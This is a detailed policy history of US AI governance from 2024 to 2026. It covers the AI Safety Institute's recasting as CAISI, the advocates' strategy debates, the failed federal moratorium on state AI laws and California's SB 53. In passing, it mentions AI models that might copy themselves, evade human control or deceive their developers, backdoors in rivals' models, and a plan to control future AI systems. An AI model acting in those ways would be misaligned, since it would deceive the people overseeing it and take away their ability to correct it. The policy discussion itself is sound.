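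Some programmes survived, including the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot to give researchers access to computing power, data and AI models. Bipartisan bills to make it permanent did not pass, according to FedScoop, although the pilot had supported more than 490 projects with help from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. NSF presented the next phase as consistent with Trump's action plan, and by September 2026 it was setting up a permanent operations centre, as Government Executive (2026) reported.

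In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Biden had told the department to create this advisory group, whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also ended the department's councils on tribal affairs and academic partnerships. The stated reason was a February order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, which had nothing to do with AI.

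Biden's drive to recruit AI specialists into government was vulnerable because recent recruits are usually on probation and are the easiest federal employees to dismiss. Officials had hired 250 people by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 in the year to September 2025, according to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing recent recruits.

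### The institute nearly disappears

The AI Safety Institute faced the same danger because it was barely a year old. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. On 11 February Vance, now vice-president, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. No one from the institute was in the American delegation.

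On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to cut 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff at Chips for America, the semiconductor programme NIST also runs. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for", and The Hill reported that managers had already told some employees they would lose their jobs.

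On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number Axios had expected. Of these, 42 worked in the semiconductor offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). The institute's researchers were therefore presumably spared. Axios did not explain why the number fell, though it noted that elsewhere in government, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had dismissed people and then asked some of them to return after seeing that critical work was suffering.

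The institute's future then remained uncertain until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in January that the institute would need at least a new name that stressed innovation and American leadership.

### What changed besides the name

In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute never had the power to limit anyone, but its list of tasks did change from the one in its founding announcement (Department of Commerce, 2023).

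| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | "lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust" | "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" |
| Standards | "standards for safety, security, and testing of AI models" | "assist industry to develop voluntary standards" |
| Risks | "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts" | "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
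| AI-generated content | "standards for authenticating AI-generated content" | No task |
| Other countries | "work with similar institutes in ally and partner nations" | "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" |
| Rivals' AI systems | No task | Look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" |

The international work changed most. In May 2024, under Lutnick's predecessor, the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced a network linking the institute with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union. Lutnick instead asked CAISI to defend American companies against foreign rules and to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

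Model testing continued. Raimondo's plan had included tests of advanced models, and the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and to work on methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. His instructions on testing were more specific than the 2023 announcement.

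Safety advocates had reason to worry about the word "demonstrable". In his 2023 order, Biden had asked about models that might copy themselves or evade human control. Researchers expect these dangers from future systems but can only partly demonstrate them in current ones. Lutnick's examples were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He mentioned covert behaviour only when discussing adversaries' systems, although an American model could also deceive its developers. The words "such as" left CAISI free to study these other dangers, but the list did not require it to.

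Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties and industry, in a statement quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Carson was right that the government would keep testing frontier models, work that advocates had feared losing in February. Carvao described the new priorities more accurately, though Carson had good reason not to dwell on them because his group still had to lobby the administration.

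### The inventory

| Instrument | Legal basis | Fate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by frontier developers | Defense Production Act, on Biden's instruction; draft rule only | Ended | It needed a president who wanted the reports |
| Reporting on foreign cloud customers | Emergency economic powers; draft rule only | Stalled | Trump's freeze on new rules |
| Memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | The 2023 order; a 2020 statute also requires guidance on use | Replaced in April 2025 | Trump ordered a revision within 60 days |
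| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department's general powers; no founding statute | Survived as CAISI with new tasks | The new administration wanted model testing for national security |
| National AI Research Resource | The 2023 order; no statute of its own | Survived and became permanent | It fitted Trump's action plan and had outside partners |
| AI Safety and Security Board | The 2023 order; a discretionary advisory committee | Abolished in March 2025 | A general cut in advisory committees |
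| Recruitment of AI specialists | The 2023 order and ordinary hiring powers | In doubt by February 2025 | Dismissals of recent recruits |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A 2020 statute told NIST to write it; voluntary | Stayed in print, with its supplement on generative AI | It cost little to keep and bound nobody |
| National-security memorandum of October 2024 | The president's own authority; the 2023 order called for it | Stayed in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026, according to the White House | Security policy often carries over between presidents, as the Institute for Law & AI noted |

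### Where the advocates' pattern fails

Many advocates concluded from these months that the next set of rules would need a firmer legal basis than an executive order. The reporting duty had depended on a president's continued support and ended when he left office, while documents that Congress had asked for stayed in place or returned in a new form.

Three cases do not fit this pattern. The AI Safety Institute and the National AI Research Resource both survived without a founding statute. The AI Diffusion Rule was a published regulation, but the Commerce Department dropped it within four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start and welcomed its end.

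Industry support does not seem to explain the difference better than legal form does. Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade association had assembled more than 45 organisations behind the institute, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, and the research resource also had corporate partners. But the administration abolished the AI Safety and Security Board, whose members included some of the industry's best-known chief executives. The reporting duty did not survive either, although OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted mandatory reporting in principle.

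Trump's appointees could also use what survived for their own purposes. Lutnick wanted a body that could compare American and foreign models and speak for American companies abroad, and the institute already had the staff and the agreements with developers. He had much less use for a quarterly reporting duty that Republicans had spent a year calling illegal.

A statute would still have affected what the surviving institutions did. Senate Democrats announced at the time that the 2024 budget set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute, but Congress had passed none of the bills that would have defined its work. Lutnick could therefore change the institute's tasks in a press release, and a later secretary could change them again.

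## The first accounts of what went wrong, December 2024 to early 2026

Advocates began to argue about their mistakes before Trump took office. On 3 December 2024, four weeks after the election, Anton Leicht asked in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) whether they could have handled the previous two years differently. Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, broadly shared the advocates' worries and already thought the 2023 order was at risk.

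### Institutes first, rules later

His main complaint was that advocates had pressed too early for rules against dangers that he thought were real but had not yet appeared, such as models that escape their users' control. These rules create paperwork immediately, but their benefit is preventing a disaster that may be years away, so almost nobody notices an improvement. To win support, advocates also had to describe vivid dangers, and politicians tended to remember the scenarios without the caveats. Some came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence at the time justified. When studies then suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility.

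Leicht thought the AI safety institutes had worked much better. They had gathered expertise and earned respect across a wide range of opinion, and founding them had met less organised resistance than regulation usually does. Politicians would listen to an established government body when the dangers became more concrete. The American institute was politically vulnerable largely because it had arrived together with Biden's contested order. Leicht concluded that advocates should have concentrated on funding the institutes, writing them into statute and protecting them, and left binding rules for later.

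He admitted that this advice assumes the dangers will grow gradually enough to give some warning. Anyone who expected a sudden jump, or thought 2023 was the only chance to legislate, should if anything have pushed harder for binding rules.

Events in early 2025 supported about half of his account. The institute lasted longer than the reporting duty, but without the statute he wanted. Advocates probably could not have won that statute by asking for less elsewhere, since Congress had passed none of the bills on the institute, even with broad industry support.

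Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy answered Leicht by name in May 2025, in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. He argued that a bill reveals opposition that already exists. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so they would have noticed any serious bill. He also argued that people would have doubted advocates' sincerity if they had warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law. One commenter thought the lobbyist count was misleading, because several lobbyists from a single firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm that year. Green-Lowe replied that he was counting the people who might notice a bill, and that money would be a better measure of influence.

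Green-Lowe argues persuasively that companies would have fought a bill whenever it came. But Leicht had also claimed that the opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, now knew one another and had their arguments ready. Green-Lowe's point about the total amount of opposition does not fully answer this, because opponents who have already worked together can do more damage than the same number of strangers. California's next attempt at a frontier AI law would be a better test of this than either man's reasoning.

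### A cause without a party

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, published on 17 February 2025, six days after Vance's speech in Paris, turned from the advocates' past mistakes to their current position. He argued that their early successes came from reaching politicians who knew they knew nothing about AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent advocates repeatedly and later founded the British institute and hosted the first summit. By 2025 politicians had their own opinions, and their aides could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

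Advocates now needed political leverage, and Leicht thought they had very little. Voters told pollsters that they supported AI safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. Neither party had adopted the cause. Leicht called safety "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", yet Democrats had not campaigned on it and had done little to defend the institute. The remaining option was what Washington calls Secret Congress, the quiet cross-party deals that pass because they attract little attention. These deals work only for measures that impose little burden on anyone, because a burdensome measure gives somebody a reason to fight it publicly.

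Leicht put much of the blame on the advocates' strategy. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, gave more weight to outside causes, including changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of rivalry over AI. Her example was the international summit series, which began in Britain as the "AI Safety Summit" and was called the "AI Action Summit" in Paris. American advocates' tactics can hardly explain an international change of mood, although they may have worsened its effects in Washington.

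Some advocates were already proposing to "learn to speak Republican" and to call their subject AI security. Leicht expected this to fail unless the agenda changed too. He argued that an official who used to run AI safety and now runs AI security will be asked what the difference is, and will need an answer other than that Republicans like the word. Advocates had added secure data centres and strict export controls to their requests, but Leicht asked which of their 2023 requests they would give up. In March, according to the summary in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he added that people should stop treating AI's move into national security as a foregone conclusion.

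The institute's new name that June fits his argument fairly well, because Lutnick changed its tasks as well.

Leicht also warned against pursuing quick wins, especially in state legislatures. If advocates backed a broad state bill and one badly written clause drove a few start-ups out of business, he argued, opponents would blame the whole movement for years. He thought the reward was too small to justify that risk, because state laws would hardly affect what the leading developers did. This is plausible for Texas, the state he named, but much less so for California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. He advised against another fight there too.

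In *The Flood*, Leicht wrote that by 2026 the safety coalition was deliberately trying to defeat early compromises on a federal law, because it expected state campaigns and growing public interest to improve the terms later. It had also joined child-safety groups, labour unions and others in a very broad alliance against a federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht granted that the alliance was good at blocking proposals, but he doubted that its members agreed on enough to support a law of their own.

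### One movement or several?

A week after the February essay, Leicht published a sequel, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), which traced the advocates' vulnerability to their origins. A few donors, chiefly the foundation Open Philanthropy, had funded most of the organisations, which recruited from the same universities and came to hold similar views. Outsiders saw a single movement, so when some groups took a risk by backing SB 1047 and failed, nearly all of them suffered for it.

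He wanted real differences between the groups. Some should be openly Republican, so that they would be involved when the party planned its platform and filled government posts. "In hindsight, starting a MAGA AI safety org in 2023 doesn't look too bad," he wrote. Others might ally with unions over lost jobs. The groups should disagree in public, because otherwise nobody would believe they were independent. Partisan groups could also raise money from donors who would never fund an AI safety organisation.

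Green-Lowe wanted nearly the opposite. Ideally, each organisation would stay acceptable to both parties, hire from both and endorse only bills with sponsors from both. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* he estimated that an average of four hours' training per person would stop well-meaning advocates from sounding partisan. That seems optimistic if Biden's support alone was enough to put Republicans off. Leicht's plan is also difficult, because groups that share funders and have long worked together cannot easily persuade a suspicious senator that they are rivals, and he himself warned against merely pretending to be.

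They also differed over how to involve the public. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an opinion piece in Transformer, criticised the field for assuming that a small group of very clever people could save the world quietly and without help. Leicht had made a similar criticism in February, when he partly blamed the movement's weak public support on its decision to be an elite one. But in September, his *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued against seeking a mass following. He wrote that most people who want AI regulated have reasons other than loss of control or misuse, so a popular movement would have to rely on motives that safety advocates do not share.

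### Too many researchers, too few lobbyists

Green-Lowe's larger argument was about money. According to the Center for AI Policy, he had worked for years as a product-safety litigator. He judged AI policy by whether anyone could enforce it. While the 2023 order was still in effect, he had praised its vision and called its lack of enforcement a dangerous mistake. In January 2025 he wrote an article in The Hill about how Congress had "dropped the ball".

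His seven-part 2025 sequence, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, started from an estimate that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe thought this ratio was backwards. Companies profit from releasing a model early and suffer only part of any harm it does. Researchers already understood that problem, he argued, and solving it would take political work. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which were good proposals described in white papers but had nobody to present them to Congress.

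Green-Lowe blamed the funders for the imbalance. He wrote that most of their staff were academic researchers who did not see the value of lobbying, and that they assessed grants too informally. He cited Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy as an example of excessive caution. Muehlhauser had written in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, and in 2023 that he "tentatively" favoured some policies. Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 there was no excuse for being tentative.

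He also thought time was short. He calculated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support from both parties might lead to working rules by October 2027. If advocates first had to spend three years building that support, the rules would start to change companies' behaviour in about 2030.

Green-Lowe had a personal stake in the argument, since his first post appealed for donations and warned that his group would have to close within 30 days without them. The three-to-one ratio is his own estimate, and he gave no example of a frontier bill that failed for lack of lobbyists. But he has a point about timing, because even a well-supported bill takes so long to pass that advocates who wait for a crisis before hiring lobbyists will probably have no law ready when it comes.

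Leicht had proposed splitting up the same organisations. Most did research, spoke for expert opinion, lobbied and campaigned in public, all under one name. He argued that lobbying made the research look biased, and that the need to appear neutral made the lobbying timid.

### A plan that rested on company promises

Other advocates had never put most of their hopes in Washington. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part post on LessWrong from April of that year, a researcher set out "the plan" for avoiding disaster as he had understood it in mid-2024:

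1. Buy time, mainly through companies' promises to stop scaling up their models if tests found dangerous capabilities.
2. Build AI systems strong enough to speed up research two or three times, and find ways to control them that work at that level.
3. Use those systems to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies would agree to pause when the danger became clear. It led advocates to invest heavily in Anthropic and in testing, since a promise that depends on test results needs good tests. A commenter objected that this was only the plan of the people around the Constellation research centre, and that others in the field had worked to preserve different plans.

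The researcher had helped write the original proposal for these promises, known as responsible scaling policies. In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, he concluded that they were unlikely to hold. Most companies had adopted weaker versions, many of which did not mention withdrawing a model. xAI had plausibly broken its policy already, and Anthropic had loosened its own. He also noted that Trump's administration had revoked or opposed many of the measures he had counted as progress.

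Commenters quarreled over his description of the administration as stupid, corrupt and chaotic. One reader warned that advocates cannot solve a national problem while half the voters believe they are hated. Another replied that the post had not attacked voters. The first reader also thought Anthropic had missed a chance to win over the right by publicly correcting racial bias in AI models, which might have earned it some defenders in its later dispute with the Defense Department.

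The researcher still answered no to the question in his title. His reasons included the American public's deep distrust of AI and large technology companies, and the growing chance that other governments would have some influence over how AI develops.

### Rules for an unfriendly president

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, published in Asterisk in 2026, drew the most direct lesson from the repeal. The title borrows an idea from engineering, where a well-designed aircraft can still land after losing an engine. The essay argued that people who write AI policy should likewise assume their allies will lose power, and should avoid rules that work only if the executive branch cooperates.

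One example was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. It would protect employees who report serious dangers from AI even where no law has been broken, which matters because few laws cover AI. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department gave no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court. A hostile department could therefore delay a case or decide it badly, but could not block it indefinitely by failing to decide.

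The essayist also wanted expertise outside the executive branch. Congress could revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and defunded in 1995. It could also fund a network of technical experts at the Federal Trade Commission to help state attorneys general, though the essayist thought this would need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber. The commission is an odd choice for a network meant to withstand presidential pressure, since Trump had already enlisted the agency against state AI laws.

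This goes further than Leicht's advice to codify the institutes, which would still leave the Commerce Secretary running the American one. The whistleblower bill gives someone outside the administration the power to act when officials won't. Asterisk's essayist accepted the drawback that spreading authority also slows down a president who wants to do something useful.

### The lessons and their tests

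By early 2026 advocates had four main alternatives to relying on a president's order. The last two columns list the events that would support or count against each one.

| Lesson | Who urged it | Who objected | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the states | The sponsors of SB 1047; the coalition that Leicht described in 2026 | Leicht: small gains, and every bad bill harms the movement | A large state puts duties on frontier developers and they comply | Congress or a court displaces the laws, or a clumsy one causes a backlash |
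| Get it into statute | Leicht, for the institutes; Green-Lowe, for binding rules; Asterisk | Leicht, to binding rules before the dangers are tangible | Congress codifies CAISI, and its tasks survive a new secretary or president | The bills stall, or Congress passes one and withholds the money |
| Use procurement and national-security law | Advocates who recast safety as security | Leicht: a new name needs a new agenda; Asterisk: procurement guidance depends on the executive | Testing duties in defence laws or contracts last under a president who dislikes regulation | Officials use contracts to punish a company for its safety limits |
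| Win support in both parties | Green-Lowe, within each group and bill; Leicht, through separate partisan groups | Leicht, to any version without real concessions | Republicans keep backing a frontier bill after the White House opposes it | Bills with sponsors from both parties still fail on party lines |

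## The defeat of the ban on state AI laws, May to December 2025

Advocates who wanted to turn to the states nearly lost that option in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a "learning period moratorium" a year earlier, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. In early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz each asked the Trump administration for some form of federal preemption. The moratorium went further than several of them had asked, because it would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place, which Congress had hardly ever done in any field.

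### Fitting a ban into a budget

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the bill's text on 11 May. Three days later his committee approved it 30 to 24 on party lines (The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*, 2025). The full House passed it 215 to 214 on 22 May, after adding an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties (IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and admitted on 3 June that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

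Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" $500 million for modernising federal computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). In June, Ted Cruz replaced this weak connection to the budget with a financial one.

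Cruz's version offered states a share of $500 million in new grants from the federal broadband programme if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. A state that took any of the new money and then enforced those laws could lose its whole share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, surprised even supporters by accepting the provision on 21 June. She reopened the question five days later, because the wording might have let the Commerce Department withhold the older money even from states that refused the new grants. Cruz's staff then rewrote the text to rule that out.

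Linking the moratorium to broadband funding helped it get past the parliamentarian but gave its opponents a better argument. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), opponents warned that the full $42 billion was at risk. The states with the most to lose were often rural and Republican. Obsolete calculated that Montana's broadband allocation equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 per cent for New York.

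### A compromise that lasted a day

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them could remove the moratorium if every Democrat voted with them. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked their leader, John Thune, to take it out. But Blackburn had also proposed a two-year pause, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and on Sunday 29 June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year one. Their text exempted laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. She also hoped that Cruz would help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

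The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law written to control chatbots burdens AI by design, so a company could argue that the law fell outside the exemption. The Institute for Law & AI published this reading on Sunday night, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made the same argument in statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation added that the ban might still cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices.

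*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, reconstructs the events of Monday. At eight that morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their senators' offices. He also urged the White House to keep Trump silent. Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening, and an hour later she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Susan Collins of Maine then joined them, providing the fourth Republican vote. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1.

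People close to these events disagree about what changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staff and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved the credit, as did Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. IAPP's *A view from DC* traced her reversal to the coalition's letter and to Cruz's refusal to drop the "burden" clause. Both probably mattered, because the lawyers gave her a specific reason to leave the deal and the populists promised to defend her if she did.

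### What 99 to 1 measures

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had supported the moratorium, said the final vote was a way for Republican leaders to reunite their members after Blackburn's reversal. He wrote that they had meant it to be 100 to 0 so that everyone would see it was not a real count. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and accepts this account, even though he strongly opposed the moratorium. Cruz, who supported the amendment in the end, acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Mowshowitz writes that Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator to vote no, was opposing every amendment on principle.

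In the hours before the vote, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the ban's opponents to 50, and Collins brought them to 51. That count is a better estimate of the real majority than the final vote. A few other Republicans had voiced doubts, so the majority may have been slightly larger, but nothing suggests it was close to 99. Most of the 52 Republicans who voted against the ban joined only after the result was clear, though Nguyen took their votes as a display of the populists' power.

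The vote shows that almost no Republican wanted to defend the moratorium in public without Trump's support. Cruz said Trump backed the five-year version, but Trump made no statement that night. The vote is weak evidence that Republican senators wanted AI regulation.

### What the opponents wanted to protect

The opponents of the moratorium had little in common except the laws they might lose.

| Opponents | Main reason |
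|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general, from both parties | They would lose laws on explicit AI-generated images, deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams |
| 17 Republican governors | It took away states' power to protect their citizens |
| Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media | It would undo state protections for children on social media and AI products |
| Blackburn and other defenders of musicians and artists | It threatened laws against copying a performer's voice or likeness |
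| The west-coast dockworkers' union | States could not protect workers from automation |
| Populist conservatives | It was an "amnesty" for technology companies they accused of censoring conservatives |

Some religious conservatives had a deeper objection. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution in AI development. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place that nothing should supersede. This objection is closer to the safety advocates' fear than anything in the attorneys general's letter. But in a May 2025 letter to the White House, Christian ministers asked for AI to accelerate "responsibly" and said they did not want it to slow down.

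The groups also did different jobs. Demand Progress, a technology-policy group, brought together more than 140 civil-society organisations, and state officials told Congress which of their laws were in danger. Bannon and Davis could reach Republican voters and the White House, while few safety advocates could. The Institute for Law & AI supplied the legal analysis, and Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode built alliances and passed the analysis to senators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, broke with much of the industry by calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times.

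Transformer wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the safety groups. That is plausible, because the deal had a good chance of passing on Sunday and few other organisations could have analysed its text overnight. But the safety groups won largely by appealing to other people's concerns. MacKenzie's announcement of the result for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, began with children, artists and consumers.

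### The second attempt

Guthrie said within days that he would look for another way to preempt state laws. On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to do this through the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time Trump took a side, calling the next day for "one Federal Standard" and telling Congress to put it in the defence bill or pass it separately. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks was leading the effort with Scalise, and that they hoped to stop emerging rules in New York and California.

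Many of the earlier opponents returned. NAAG sent Congress the letter from 36 attorneys general on 25 November. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA* reported that more than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, and that faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions sent separate letters. Thune called the proposal "controversial" and said the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights", according to Fox News. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported.

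The second defeat is in one respect better evidence of Republican resistance, because Trump had by then publicly asked for preemption and still did not get it. But the Senate's rules also made preemption harder to pass. A defence bill ordinarily needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already called the proposal "a poison pill". The proposal's backers had also lost the advantage of surprise.

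Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat mainly to the lack of a serious federal standard to replace state laws. It noted that Nathan Leamer, who runs an industry-funded group, had endorsed a framework late in the fight that would have seemed too broad six months earlier. The opposition had therefore increased the concessions needed to pass preemption. Transformer also expected Trump to be wary of the industry's advice in future, but nine days after Scalise's concession he signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

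### A coalition for what?

After the first vote, Transformer called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and guessed that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports this, because she accepted the ban while she believed it spared children and artists. A narrower ban was a real possibility, since TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had suggested a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models.

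The guess may still be wrong. Governors and senators who cared about states' rights would have disliked a narrow ban too, and Democrats had little reason to help with any part of Trump's budget bill. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that putting it in Trump's bill had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose state AI rules, as Nancy Pelosi had done with SB 1047. A separate bill that banned only state frontier AI laws might have attracted some of those Democrats. The November attempt did not settle the matter, because its backers had not published a text when it began and many people expected another broad ban.

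Several partners said publicly that they would accept preemption on the right terms. A representative of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told StateScoop that a good federal standard might have justified overriding some state laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who campaigned against the moratorium, wanted federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle the rest. Under that division, frontier safety could easily be a federal matter. Amba Kak said in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that it was easy for everyone to agree on "what we don't want".

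Mowshowitz wrote that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk during the fight. He overstated this a little, since Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. But she said it while defending states' rights, and nobody in the Senate proposed a plan for governing advanced AI. Mowshowitz concluded that opponents of a bad bill can use every objection available, while people who want to pass a good one must explain what it is really for. One commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson, that advocates should build a giant coalition by adding measures other people care about. That might pass a bill, but the rules on frontier AI would be the easiest part to trade away.

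It is hard to tell from public opinion how deep the agreement went. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that around 70 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats were "not excited" about AI. He named no poll, question or sample. Even if the figure is right, people can be unenthusiastic about AI without having a view on catastrophic risk or on who should regulate AI.

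The victory also hurt some of the partners. Leaders of the commerce committees in both chambers had planned to take up child-safety bills next, but Blackburn's reversal annoyed them. IAPP thought this made her Kids Online Safety Act and her bill on digital replicas much less likely to advance.

Some of the populists later moved closer to the safety advocates' position. In a May 2026 letter reported by Axios, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Steinhauser also signed it, so the letter was partly the work of a safety group with conservative leadership, the kind Leicht had wished for in 2025.

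## State laws on frontier AI, September 2025 to September 2026

The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, which left California free to try again after Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the first state law written for frontier models, and by July 2026 New York and Illinois had enacted laws covering the same companies in nearly the same words. A president cannot revoke these laws by executive order, but advocates got them by asking for much less than they had wanted in SB 1047.

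### From the veto to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of AI experts, who published the final version in June 2025. They strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 along those lines. According to the analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the bill's sponsors were the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had also co-sponsored SB 1047.

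Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law", SB 53. Wiener dropped the duty of reasonable care, the yearly audit and the shutdown requirement, but kept the published safety plan, the incident reports and the protection for whistleblowers. In the policy archive AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, which are not binding.

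SB 53 keeps its predecessor's compute threshold, despite Newsom's objection in 2024 to judging models by size. To address the objection, Wiener had the bill require the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller models might later need their own law. The objection probably mattered less once covered developers faced paperwork instead of liability for a disaster.

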